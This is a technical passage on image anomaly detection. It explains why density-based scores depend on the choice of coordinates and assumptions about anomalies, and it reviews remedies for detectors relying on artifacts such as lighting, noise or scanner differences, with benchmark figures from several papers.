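Defining anomalies as points of low density, as Ruff and colleagues do, seems to avoid this problem. But a density depends on how we describe the data. Suppose a factory makes rods with diameters x between 0 and 1 cm, and the density of diameters is 2x, so thin rods are rare. If we describe the rods by u = x² instead, which is proportional to their cross-sectional area, the density becomes

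p(u) = 2x / (du/dx) = 2x / 2x = 1

No area is less likely than another. With v = x⁴, which is proportional to a rod's resistance to bending, the ranking even reverses.

| Measurement | Density | The 5% of rods with the lowest density |
|---|---|---|
| x (diameter) | 2x | thinner than 0.22 cm |
| x² (area) | 1 | none stand out |
| x⁴ (resistance to bending) | 1/(2x²) | thicker than 0.97 cm |

All three measurements contain the same information about each rod. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, switching between such measurements shouldn't affect which points are anomalous. They show that for almost any continuous distribution, a change of coordinates can affect which points a density-based detector flags. If the density is positive throughout a convex region, some invertible change of coordinates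 makes it uniform. Others can produce almost any ranking of the points by density, even when they change only one coordinate.

Training a network to produce features with a known distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, doesn't settle which points are anomalous. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a change of coordinates that swaps the densities of a normal and an anomalous point but leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

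They also give an example with coloured pixels. Almost all the pixels are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. (The paper prints the white share as 1001⁻³, but its densities require 1/1001.) Only the dark grey pixels count as anomalous, even though white stands out to the eye, because the black pixels spread over 1,000 times as many colours as the white ones, which gives both the same density.

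These examples were constructed deliberately, but ordinary software can have a similar effect. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) calculated how the density changes when colours are described by hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue. For 20 CIFAR-10 photographs, the negative log-likelihood shifted by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension. In the best-known failure of density models, the negative log-likelihood averaged 3.46 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 for house numbers, a gap of 1.07. Switching colour systems can therefore change the difference between two photographs' scores by more than this gap. Dauncey and colleagues conclude that some images could change from normal to anomalous, but they don't count how many.

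### Replies to the coordinate argument

Zhang and colleagues reply that no change of coordinates can turn a density of zero into a positive one. If anomalies lie where normal images never occur, a perfect density model detects them in any coordinates. They find this plausible for CIFAR-10, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from a distribution of animals and vehicles. They therefore attribute missed anomalies to estimation errors, which can be small. Suppose a million normal images are equally likely, and a model wrongly assigns 1% of the probability to 10,000 anomalous images. The model still generates normal images 99% of the time, but each anomalous image has a probability of 1 in a million, slightly higher than the 0.99 in a million for each normal image.

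Le Lan and Dinh object that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images makes the density positive everywhere. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can't be tested.

Which side is right hardly matters for artifacts. If good parts are always round and always appear on blue, a round part on grey and a square part on blue both have a density of zero, so a perfect model would flag both.

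Another proposal, from *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), is to flag images with unusually high density as well as unusually low density. This test also depends on the coordinates, because every point passes it in coordinates that make the density uniform. Zhang and colleagues also consider the rule arbitrary. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, it would reject a long sequence of all heads, even though that is the most likely single sequence.

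Dauncey and colleagues instead use a gradient that measures how strongly a new image would change the model's parameters. This gradient is the same in all coordinates, and their method beat the typicality test for most pairs of models and datasets. But they caution that the parameters can still contain assumptions about which images are close to each other, in which case the result depends on the architecture instead of the coordinates.

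Some researchers accept that they have to choose the space in which they estimate density. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) uses the outputs of a pretrained network instead of pixels. This may well work better, but the network's features then determine what counts as anomalous.

### Every density score assumes something about anomalies

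In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) supply the missing information through a reference distribution μ. They divide the density of the normal data at x by the density of μ at x, and count x as anomalous if this ratio, h(x), is at most some threshold ρ.

They prove that finding these points is equivalent to training a classifier to separate normal examples from examples drawn from μ. If a share s of all the examples is normal, the probability that an example at x is normal is

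s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s)

This is above one half exactly when h(x) > (1 − s)/s, so setting s = 1/(1 + ρ) gives the desired boundary. Density-based one-class learning is therefore classification against an assumed distribution of anomalies.

Anomaly detectors often assume that anomalies are uniformly distributed. Steinwart and colleagues list Gaussian mixtures, nearest-neighbour density estimates and KDE among the methods that assume this implicitly. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that if the assumption holds, scoring by the density of the normal data gives the best possible AUROC.

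This explains why the rods change rank. Anomalies that are uniform in diameter are not uniform in area, so switching from one measurement to the other changes the assumption about how anomalies are distributed. If μ stays the same, the ratio doesn't depend on the coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh recommend such ratios for this reason, but they note that someone still has to guess the distribution of anomalies.

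A different assumption about where anomalies lie can make a detector considerably better or worse. In an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), normal values follow a bell curve around 0 and anomalies follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data scores each value by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Treating higher values as more anomalous gives 92.1%. But if the anomalies lay around −2, the perfect model would still reach 85.5%, while the second method would fall to 7.9%.

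A uniform distribution over pixel values is a strange assumption for images, because almost every image drawn from it looks like static. KDE on raw pixels in effect separates bottles from static, a task that doesn't require weighting cracks more than reflections.

The assumption about anomalies also determines how an artifact affects the score. Suppose all good parts are round, with 99% on a blue background and 1% on grey. The table compares two assumptions. Under the first, anomalies are split equally among the four combinations of shape (round or square) and background. Under the second, half the anomalies are square, but 99% are on blue and 1% on grey, as with good parts.

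| Image | Share of good parts | Ratio h, all combinations equal | Ratio h, backgrounds as for good parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round on blue | 99% | 3.96 | 2 |
| Round on grey | 1% | 0.04 | 2 |
| Square on blue | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Square on grey | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.5 rejects good parts on grey under the first assumption and accepts them under the second. The second assumption makes the background a nuisance factor, a property that varies in the data and should not affect the anomaly score. This works only because some good parts appear on grey. If none did, the second assumption would put no anomalies on grey either, and the ratio there would be 0/0. With no examples on grey, the classifier's design would again determine its output there.

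### What irrelevant features cost

It would be convenient if a large enough network could avoid these choices by representing every property of an image. Reiss and colleagues argue that this makes each single anomaly harder to find. In their model, an image has d independent attributes, each with a standard Gaussian distribution in normal images. An anomaly shifts one attribute by Δ, and the detector scores the sum of all squared attributes. For large d and a fixed false-alarm rate, they derive

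detection rate − false-alarm rate ≈ Δ² · e^(−y²/2) / √(4πd)

where y sets the threshold. The detector's advantage over random guessing shrinks with the square root of the number of attributes. Suppose the anomaly shifts its attribute by three standard deviations and the false-alarm rate is 5%. A detector that looks only at this attribute finds 85% of anomalies. With 100 attributes it finds about 16%, and with 10,000 about 6%, barely more than its false-alarm rate.

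The size of the loss depends on how the detector combines the attributes. With 100 attributes, a detector that scored only the largest deviation would find about 35% of the same anomalies. PatchCore takes the maximum over patches, which may be one reason it works well with thousands of them, although it still sums squared differences over the features within each patch.

Reiss and colleagues found a similar effect in medical records with eight attributes per patient, where healthy people counted as normal and people with diabetes as anomalous. They added the attributes one at a time, starting with the most relevant. Detection improved up to the fourth attribute and got worse with each one after that.

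The image experiments used photographs and renderings with known attributes. In each test, one value of an attribute, such as one facial expression, was normal and all others were anomalous. The experiments compared two ways of scoring the same features: the distance to the nearest normal images, and a linear classifier trained with labelled anomalies. The table gives the AUROC for features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2.

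| Images | What made an image anomalous | Distance to normal images | Classifier with labelled anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Camera height | 77.4% | 83.7% |
| Cars | Car model | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Faces (RaFD) | Identity | 100% | 100% |
| Faces (RaFD) | Expression | 60.0% | 89.2% |
| Celebrities | Hair colour | 58.5% | 87.1% |
| Celebrities | Beard style | 60.6% | 94.2% |

The features contain a good deal of information about expressions and beards, but it has little effect on the distance because other properties outweigh it. This supports the claim that irrelevant features harm detection, but it doesn't show that richer features make detection worse overall. DINO's average was higher on all three datasets than that of CSI, a detector that learns its features from the normal images alone (on celebrities, for instance, 58.1% compared with 50.7%).

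Li and colleagues tested stronger features on a related task, recognizing images from outside the categories a network was trained on. They measured each image's distance from the normal features, relative to the spread of those features. Keeping only the combinations of features that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the best combinations for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing which kinds of unfamiliar images to expect.

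Even with features from the largest model tested, a version of DINOv2, a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC. The best of six common scores did worse than this classifier for every model, and selecting features with hindsight closed much of the gap. So performance improved slowly with model size, and irrelevant features remained a problem. These tests used new object categories instead of defects, and newer networks may have narrowed the gap.

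*Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) concludes that no single set of features suits every task, because a detector needs the smallest set that includes the anomalous attribute. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) recommends comparing detectors within types of application instead of looking for the detector with the best average over all datasets.

### What additional information can settle

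Labelled anomalies replace the assumed distribution with examples from the real one. In the test on facial expressions, they raised the AUROC from 60.0% to 89.2% with the same features. But they cover only the anomalies someone has already found.

Auxiliary outliers, such as the unrelated photographs in outlier exposure or FCDD's coloured blobs, are a guess at that distribution. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognized bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than skyscrapers. In another test, outlier exposure improved the detection of most kinds of unfamiliar photographs but not of handwritten digits. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy on altered images of familiar categories by more than 10%, so training on auxiliary outliers can make a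 model less tolerant of harmless changes.

An engineer can also name the attribute that matters. Reiss and colleagues trained features to distinguish the values of one attribute in the normal images, such as head angle, and then looked for values missing from training. The table gives the average AUROC with the right attribute, with a wrong one, and for the best of four detectors given no attribute.

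| Images | No attribute named | Right attribute | Wrong attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 76.2% | 83.3% | 64.3% |
| Faces (RaFD) | 84.2% | 90.2% | 76.0% |
| Celebrities | 55.2% | 61.9% | 57.2% |

On cars and faces, naming the wrong attribute gave worse results than naming none. For example, when identity was the relevant attribute, the AUROC was 99.9% with features trained on identity but 72.8% with features trained on head angle.

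Naming a nuisance factor is often easier, because it doesn't require knowing what the defects look like. Cohen and colleagues ask operators only for attributes to ignore. For the parts on blue and grey backgrounds, "ignore the background" means that a change of background doesn't count as an anomaly, but it leaves open whether a change in any other property does. Ignoring a factor can also be a mistake, since an engineer who excludes colour because the lamps vary may no longer find rust.

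### A model error or an incomplete question?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar images get high densities because the model is flawed. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that even a perfect model can't identify anomalies without a specification of what counts as one. Neither paper tests industrial or medical detectors, but both diagnoses can apply to them. Asking what a perfect model of the normal images would do helps to distinguish the two diagnoses.

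All good planks have grain, so a perfect model of normal data would not give a plank a high score for ordinary grain. KDE on raw pixels makes this error, and an autoencoder makes a similar one when it fails to reconstruct the rim of a normal bottle. Better models can reduce such errors without any information about defects, as patch detectors did for grain.

Even a perfect model of the training data would give a high anomaly score to a scan from an unfamiliar scanner, because the scan does differ from that data. The score correctly reflects this difference, but the hospital wanted to know whether the patient is ill. With more scans from the old scanner, the model would distinguish the new scanner's images more reliably. Scans of healthy people from the new scanner would help, because the training data would then include normal images from both scanners.

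Neither diagnosis quite fits the resizing experiment. Suppose the noise in the training images is Gaussian and an image has D numbers. Under a perfect density model, the noise adds D/2 on average to an image's anomaly score, the negative log-density. If antialiasing cuts the noise variance to a sixteenth, the noise adds only D/32. A defective product would then score lower than an average good product did before antialiasing, as long as the defect adds less than the difference of 15D/32, so even the perfect model would miss it. A typicality test would flag good and defective products alike, because all the antialiased images are unusually clean. To find the defect both with and without antialiasing, the engineer has to specify that the amount of noise doesn't make an image anomalous.

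## Can reliance on artifacts be removed?

If the amount of noise in an image shouldn't affect its score, an engineer can enforce this by blurring every image before it reaches the detector. Other artifacts need other remedies, which differ mainly in how much the engineer has to know about the artifact beforehand.

### Blurring away fine noise

Kauffmann and colleagues tried blurring the input images for the detectors that had missed defects after the resizing software changed. They placed an 11 × 11 pixel Gaussian blur in front of each detector before training, so it smooths both the stored and the new images. The table gives the average F1 over the five product categories.

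| Detector | Original images, no blur | Original images, blur | Antialiased images, no blur | Antialiased images, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| ℓ1 version | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| ℓ4 version | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

On average, the blur improved the results of D2Neighbors and PatchCore on the original images. Wood was an exception for PatchCore, whose F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.95. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that blurred images pass through PatchCore's network better, which would explain why its results improved even without a change of software.

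Blurring can remove noise, but it can also weaken small defects. Suppose a blur replaces each pixel in a row with the average of that pixel and its right neighbour. Noise that alternates between +1 and −1 disappears. A defect that differs from normal by 1 over ten pixels becomes nine pixels of 1 and two of 0.5, so it keeps 95% of its squared difference. A one-pixel scratch of the same strength becomes two pixels of 0.5 and keeps only half.

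A wider blur removes more. A plain average over 11 × 11 pixels would reduce the squared difference from a long, straight, one-pixel-wide scratch to about 9% of its original value, and that from independent pixel noise to about 0.8%. The scratch would stand out more from the noise but less from anything the blur leaves unchanged, such as uneven lighting. A Gaussian blur of the same size removes less because it gives the central pixels more weight.

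The experiment's setup favours the blur. It covers only categories on which D2Neighbors already did well, and antialiasing removes much of the same fine detail as the blur, so the old and new images look almost alike once blurred. The result supports the diagnosis that fine noise caused the misses, but it provides little evidence about whether blurring would help with other changes. It wouldn't help with darker pictures, for instance, because averaging preserves a uniform change in brightness.

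Some known artifacts have no frequency range of their own. CLIP's features, for example, respond strongly to text, such as the logos on garbage trucks. Kauffmann and colleagues used these features to build a classifier of truck types. It was 85.0% accurate on ordinary pictures and 80.5% accurate when they added a logo to every picture. Deleting the five feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text raised the accuracy with logos to 85.0%, while the accuracy on ordinary pictures was 85.2%. Deleting 20 maps instead gave 81.2% on both, presumably because some of those maps also carried useful information. An engineer could prune an anomaly detector in the same way, but would first have to notice what it responds to.

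### Learning to ignore a labelled factor

Factories and hospitals often know which camera or scanner produced each image. A network can use such labels to learn features that ignore the difference. Red PANDA, the method by Cohen and colleagues, starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet and continues training on normal images, each labelled with the value of the nuisance factor. The training has three objectives:

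- Images with the same nuisance value should have features that lie far apart. Each group then spreads evenly over a sphere, so the distribution of the features no longer reveals the group.
- An image and a slightly altered copy, for example a blurred one, should have similar features.
- A generator should be able to rebuild the image from its features and the nuisance value. Because the generator receives the nuisance value separately, the features only need to contain everything else.

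The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest normal image, measured in these features. Matching the distributions doesn't guarantee that the features match image by image. For example, photographs and sketches of shoes could both cover the sphere evenly, with photographed boots lying where sketched sandals are. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this but report that the features often line up in practice.

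The evaluation left some harmless combinations out of the training data, such as one car model seen from one angle. A good detector should score these new combinations like familiar normal images, which corresponds to an AUROC of 50%. The table compares the unmodified pretrained features with Red PANDA.

| Images | Factor to ignore | AUROC, true anomalies | AUROC, harmless new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
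| Cars3D | Camera angle | 94.6% → 98.5% | 56.4% → 50.6% |
| SmallNORB (various objects) | Camera direction | 90.8% → 95.3% | 81.9% → 58.1% |
| Edges2Shoes | Photograph or sketch | 50.0% → 78.1% | 63.1% → 71.1% |

On shoes, Red PANDA became much better at detecting slippers, the true anomalies, but it also gave the harmless combinations higher scores relative to familiar images. Photographs and sketches look very different, and the training data contained boots only as photographs and sandals only as sketches. Cohen and colleagues expect their method to perform worse when the groups have little in common.

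Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, developed a penalty that researchers can add to existing detectors. It requires normal images from several labelled environments, such as hospitals:

penalty = Σ MMD( p(Z | normal, e), p(Z | normal, e′) ), summed over all pairs of different environments e and e′

Z stands for the features of an image. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It compares their averages after a transformation that makes differences in spread or shape also affect those averages.

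A network could bring this penalty to zero by giving every image the same features, which would make anomalies undetectable. The detector's ordinary training objective has to prevent this. In the experiments, performance rose and then fell as the penalty's weight increased.

Carvalho and colleagues tested six detectors, including Red PANDA. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals, they trained the detectors on normal tissue from two or three hospitals and tested them on finding tumours in images from the others. The penalty raised the AUROC by 2 to 8%.

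The second test used pictures of birds, with waterbirds as the normal class. The training data showed 3,498 waterbirds over land but only 184 over water. Without the penalty, the detectors were noticeably worse at recognizing land birds as anomalies when all the test pictures showed water. With the penalty, they nearly matched their performance on land backgrounds, and the AUROC rose by 5 to 15%. The AUROC also rose on the familiar land backgrounds, so resistance to the change of background may not explain the whole gain.

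### When the artifact and the defect overlap

These methods can remove too much information if normal products differ between environments. Suppose all good parts on a blue background are round and all good parts on grey are oval. If the features describe only the part and have the same distribution on both backgrounds, they can't distinguish round from oval. The detector would then accept an oval part on blue, even if that part should have been round.

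A defect can also change the same property as the artifact. For example, rust and a different lamp both change colour. The training data contains only normal images, so the penalty makes features independent of the environment only among those images. Carvalho and colleagues conjecture that this is enough when an anomaly doesn't affect the properties that vary between environments, but rust affects colour, which also varies with the lamp.

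Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *NFAD*, measured how much defects and nuisance factors overlap. Their method, which needs no labels, alters normal images, for instance by changing the brightness, contrast or colour temperature or by replacing the background, and compares the features before and after. Because the object stays the same, the differences show the directions in which the nuisance moves the features. The method keeps the 16 strongest directions for lighting and 16 for background, out of 768 dimensions.

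The detector computes its score from the difference between an image's features and a reconstruction of them. If these differences pointed in random directions, the 32 nuisance directions would contain about 4% of their squared length. On AeBAD-S, a dataset of aircraft engine blades, these directions contained 42.0% for defective patches and 42.1% for normal ones. They also contained 58.1% of the difference between the average defective patch and the average normal patch. Defects and nuisance factors therefore change many of the same features, so removing the nuisance directions also removes part of the signal from defects.

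Cao and colleagues remove these directions anyway, because defective and normal patches lose similar proportions of their scores. Suppose lighting affects only feature 1, and a normal patch has the residual (1.5, 2) while a defective one has (3, 4). Their scores, which are the squared lengths of the residuals, are 6.25 and 25. A different lamp adds 4 to feature 1, so the normal patch becomes (5.5, 2) and scores 34.25, causing a false alarm. Without feature 1, the normal patch scores 4 under either lamp and the defective one scores 16. But a defect with the residual (5, 0) would score 0 and be missed.

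Removing the nuisance directions raised image-level AUROC from 86.7% to 91.0% on AeBAD-S, which includes real changes in background, lighting and viewpoint. AUROC also rose slightly on two ordinary benchmarks, MVTec AD (98.3% to 99.0%) and VisA (98.2% to 98.9%). The gain depended on the network, ranging from 0.3 to 20 points across eight networks.

On AeBAD-S, NFAD scored 91.0%, compared with 80.3% for Dinomaly and 68.5% for PatchCore. More than half of NFAD's lead over each comes from its underlying detector, which scored 86.7% without the removal. The 91.0% is the average of four AUROCs, one for each condition, so, as with INP-Former's results, the scores could shift between conditions without changing it.

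For anomaly maps, Cao and colleagues remove fewer directions. They keep those that vary mainly within an image, because a defect is usually local, whereas a new lamp tends to change the whole image.

### Training with labelled or artificial defects

Training on labelled defects can teach a detector directly what matters. Liznerski and colleagues found that FCDD located defects better when they trained it with a few defective images and their masks. The same approach could reduce reliance on artifacts, but they measured only localization in that experiment.

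The masks are important because a label for the whole image doesn't specify why it is defective. If a factory photographed all its rejects under a warmer lamp, a classifier could separate them by colour, just as FCDD separated horses by their watermark. A colour cast covers the whole picture, so it can't be used to distinguish the pixels inside a mask from those outside. Training the map to match the mask therefore discourages the detector from relying on the cast. The mask wouldn't help with an artifact that always lies on the defect, such as an inspector's pen mark. The examples also cover only known defects.

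Efe and Temizel edit normal images to create defects, so they don't need real ones. A person describes what a correct product looks like, and a language model proposes 20 ways to violate that description, such as putting two pushpins in a compartment meant for one. An image editor then applies one of these changes to each normal image, and people check the results with the help of another model.

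An edited picture largely keeps the lighting and camera position of the original, so the classifier cannot use either to tell which picture contains the anomaly. This may be why darkening the images and zooming out hardly lowered the classifier's AUROC, although it was less accurate than the best detectors on unchanged images.

Image editing can also introduce its own artifacts, subtle traces that the classifier could learn to recognize instead of the misplaced parts. But the anomalies in the test set are real and contain no such traces, so the classifier must have learned more than this to detect them.

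### Changing the training images

Augmentation adds altered copies of normal images to the training data so that the detector learns to tolerate the alteration. Efe and Temizel included changes in brightness and zoom during training in a second version.

| Training | Unchanged test images | Darkened or zoomed-out images mixed in | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without these changes | 93.2% | 92.5% | 0.7 points |
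| With these changes | 94.9% | 94.1% | 0.8 points |

Augmentation improved the classifier on both test sets by about the same amount, so it didn't make the classifier less sensitive to the changes. Detectors that store normal images might benefit more, because they could then match a dark product to a dark stored image. But a detector that learns to tolerate an artifact can also tolerate similar defects. For example, the artificial stripes in *HLGFA* could cause a detector to miss thin scratches.

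Efe and Temizel also repeat a warning from the RobustAD benchmark that training with the same alterations a benchmark uses can leak information about the test into the training data. A good result then shows that the detector handles those alterations, but it may not handle others.

Using real photographs avoids the question of whether artificial changes are realistic. A factory could photograph its good parts under several lamps and with several cameras, choosing the combination at random for each part. This makes the lighting unrelated to the shape of the part, so each group contains similar parts, as Red PANDA requires. The defective parts in the test set must be photographed the same way, or a detector could still identify them by the lamp. However, each combination gets fewer images. With four lamps and three cameras, 209 bottles would leave about 17 per combination.

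Hospitals can rarely assign patients to scanners at random, but they can harmonize the scans afterwards, which means adjusting them so that images from different scanners have similar statistics. Suppose healthy tissue has an average brightness of 0.5 at hospital A and 0.6 at hospital B. Subtracting 0.1 from the brightness values in hospital B's scans removes this difference.

Harmonization can also remove signs of disease. If both scanners are identical but hospital B contributed only patients, whose disease makes the tissue brighter by 0.1, harmonization would make them look healthy. The adjustment should therefore be estimated from healthy people at both hospitals. Even then, if the healthy people at one hospital are older, the adjustment would remove some of the normal effects of age.

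### Averaging detectors when the artifact is unknown

If nobody knows which artifact to expect, an engineer can combine detectors that make different mistakes. Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) averaged the scores of KDE, the autoencoder and the deep one-class model, which they call bagging. They first rescaled each detector's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the training images.

On MVTec AD, the average had a lower AUROC than the deep model alone but also a lower Clever Hans score. Kauffmann and colleagues rank it first on the two measures together. Its heatmaps covered more kinds of features and overlapped with the defects more often, but they were still far from matching the defect masks.

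This is weak evidence that averaging reduces reliance on artifacts. The Clever Hans score falls whenever the AUROC falls, even if the heatmaps stay the same. Averaging can also fill the gaps in a patchy heatmap, which makes it more similar to the mask without changing what the deep model responds to. Kauffmann and colleagues expect the average to generalize better, but they didn't test this after a change in the images.

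They compare the average to a logical "or", which would flag an image if any of the detectors did. A simple calculation shows where that comparison breaks down:

| What changes in the image | Rise in the three scores | Rise in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Defect that all detectors find | 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| Artifact that affects one detector | 3, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Defect that one detector finds | 2, 0, 0 | 0.67 |
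| Artifact that affects all detectors | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |

Averaging the three detectors reduces the influence of an artifact that affects only one of them, but it also weakens the signal from a defect that only one of them finds. It doesn't help with an artifact that affects all three equally.

### Tests on unfamiliar artifacts

Most of these remedies target an artifact that someone has already identified, so it matters whether they also work on others. Cao and colleagues tested this by adding defocus blur and Gaussian noise to VisA images, two alterations that their method does not use to find nuisance directions. Removing those directions still raised the AUROC by 4.5 points under the strongest noise, compared with at most 5.9 points for contrast, which the method does use.

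NFAD also doesn't model the changes in viewpoint in AeBAD-S. Its AUROC under those changes was 86.0%, its lowest among the four conditions. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the method generalizes, but we can't tell from this figure alone whether removing the nuisance directions helped.

The tests on Camelyon17 resemble deployment more closely because the detectors had to handle images from hospitals that weren't in the training data. Carvalho and colleagues knew that staining and imaging differ between hospitals, but training didn't include the particular differences at the test hospitals.

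*SuperADD* (2026) describes a competition that tests detectors on the private part of MVTec AD 2. Transparent products, such as vials and fruit jelly, are particularly sensitive to the lighting changes there. Competitors can't tune their detectors to the private images, but they know the lighting will change. So in all these tests, the researchers knew at least what kind of change to expect.

Comparing results across datasets is a poor substitute for such tests. *SPARC* reports that PatchCore's image-level AUROC is 99.1% on MVTec AD and 71.0% on AeBAD-S, but the datasets also differ in products, defects and overall difficulty. Comparisons within AeBAD-S, however, confirm that a change in viewpoint substantially lowers performance.

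An engineer can also wait until a new artifact appears and then adapt the detector to images that contain it. *SPARC* does this with a few images and notes that most earlier adaptation methods have requirements that can't be met in this situation. The engineer would still have to check that the new images show good products, since a detector that treats them all as normal could learn to accept a defect along with the artifact.
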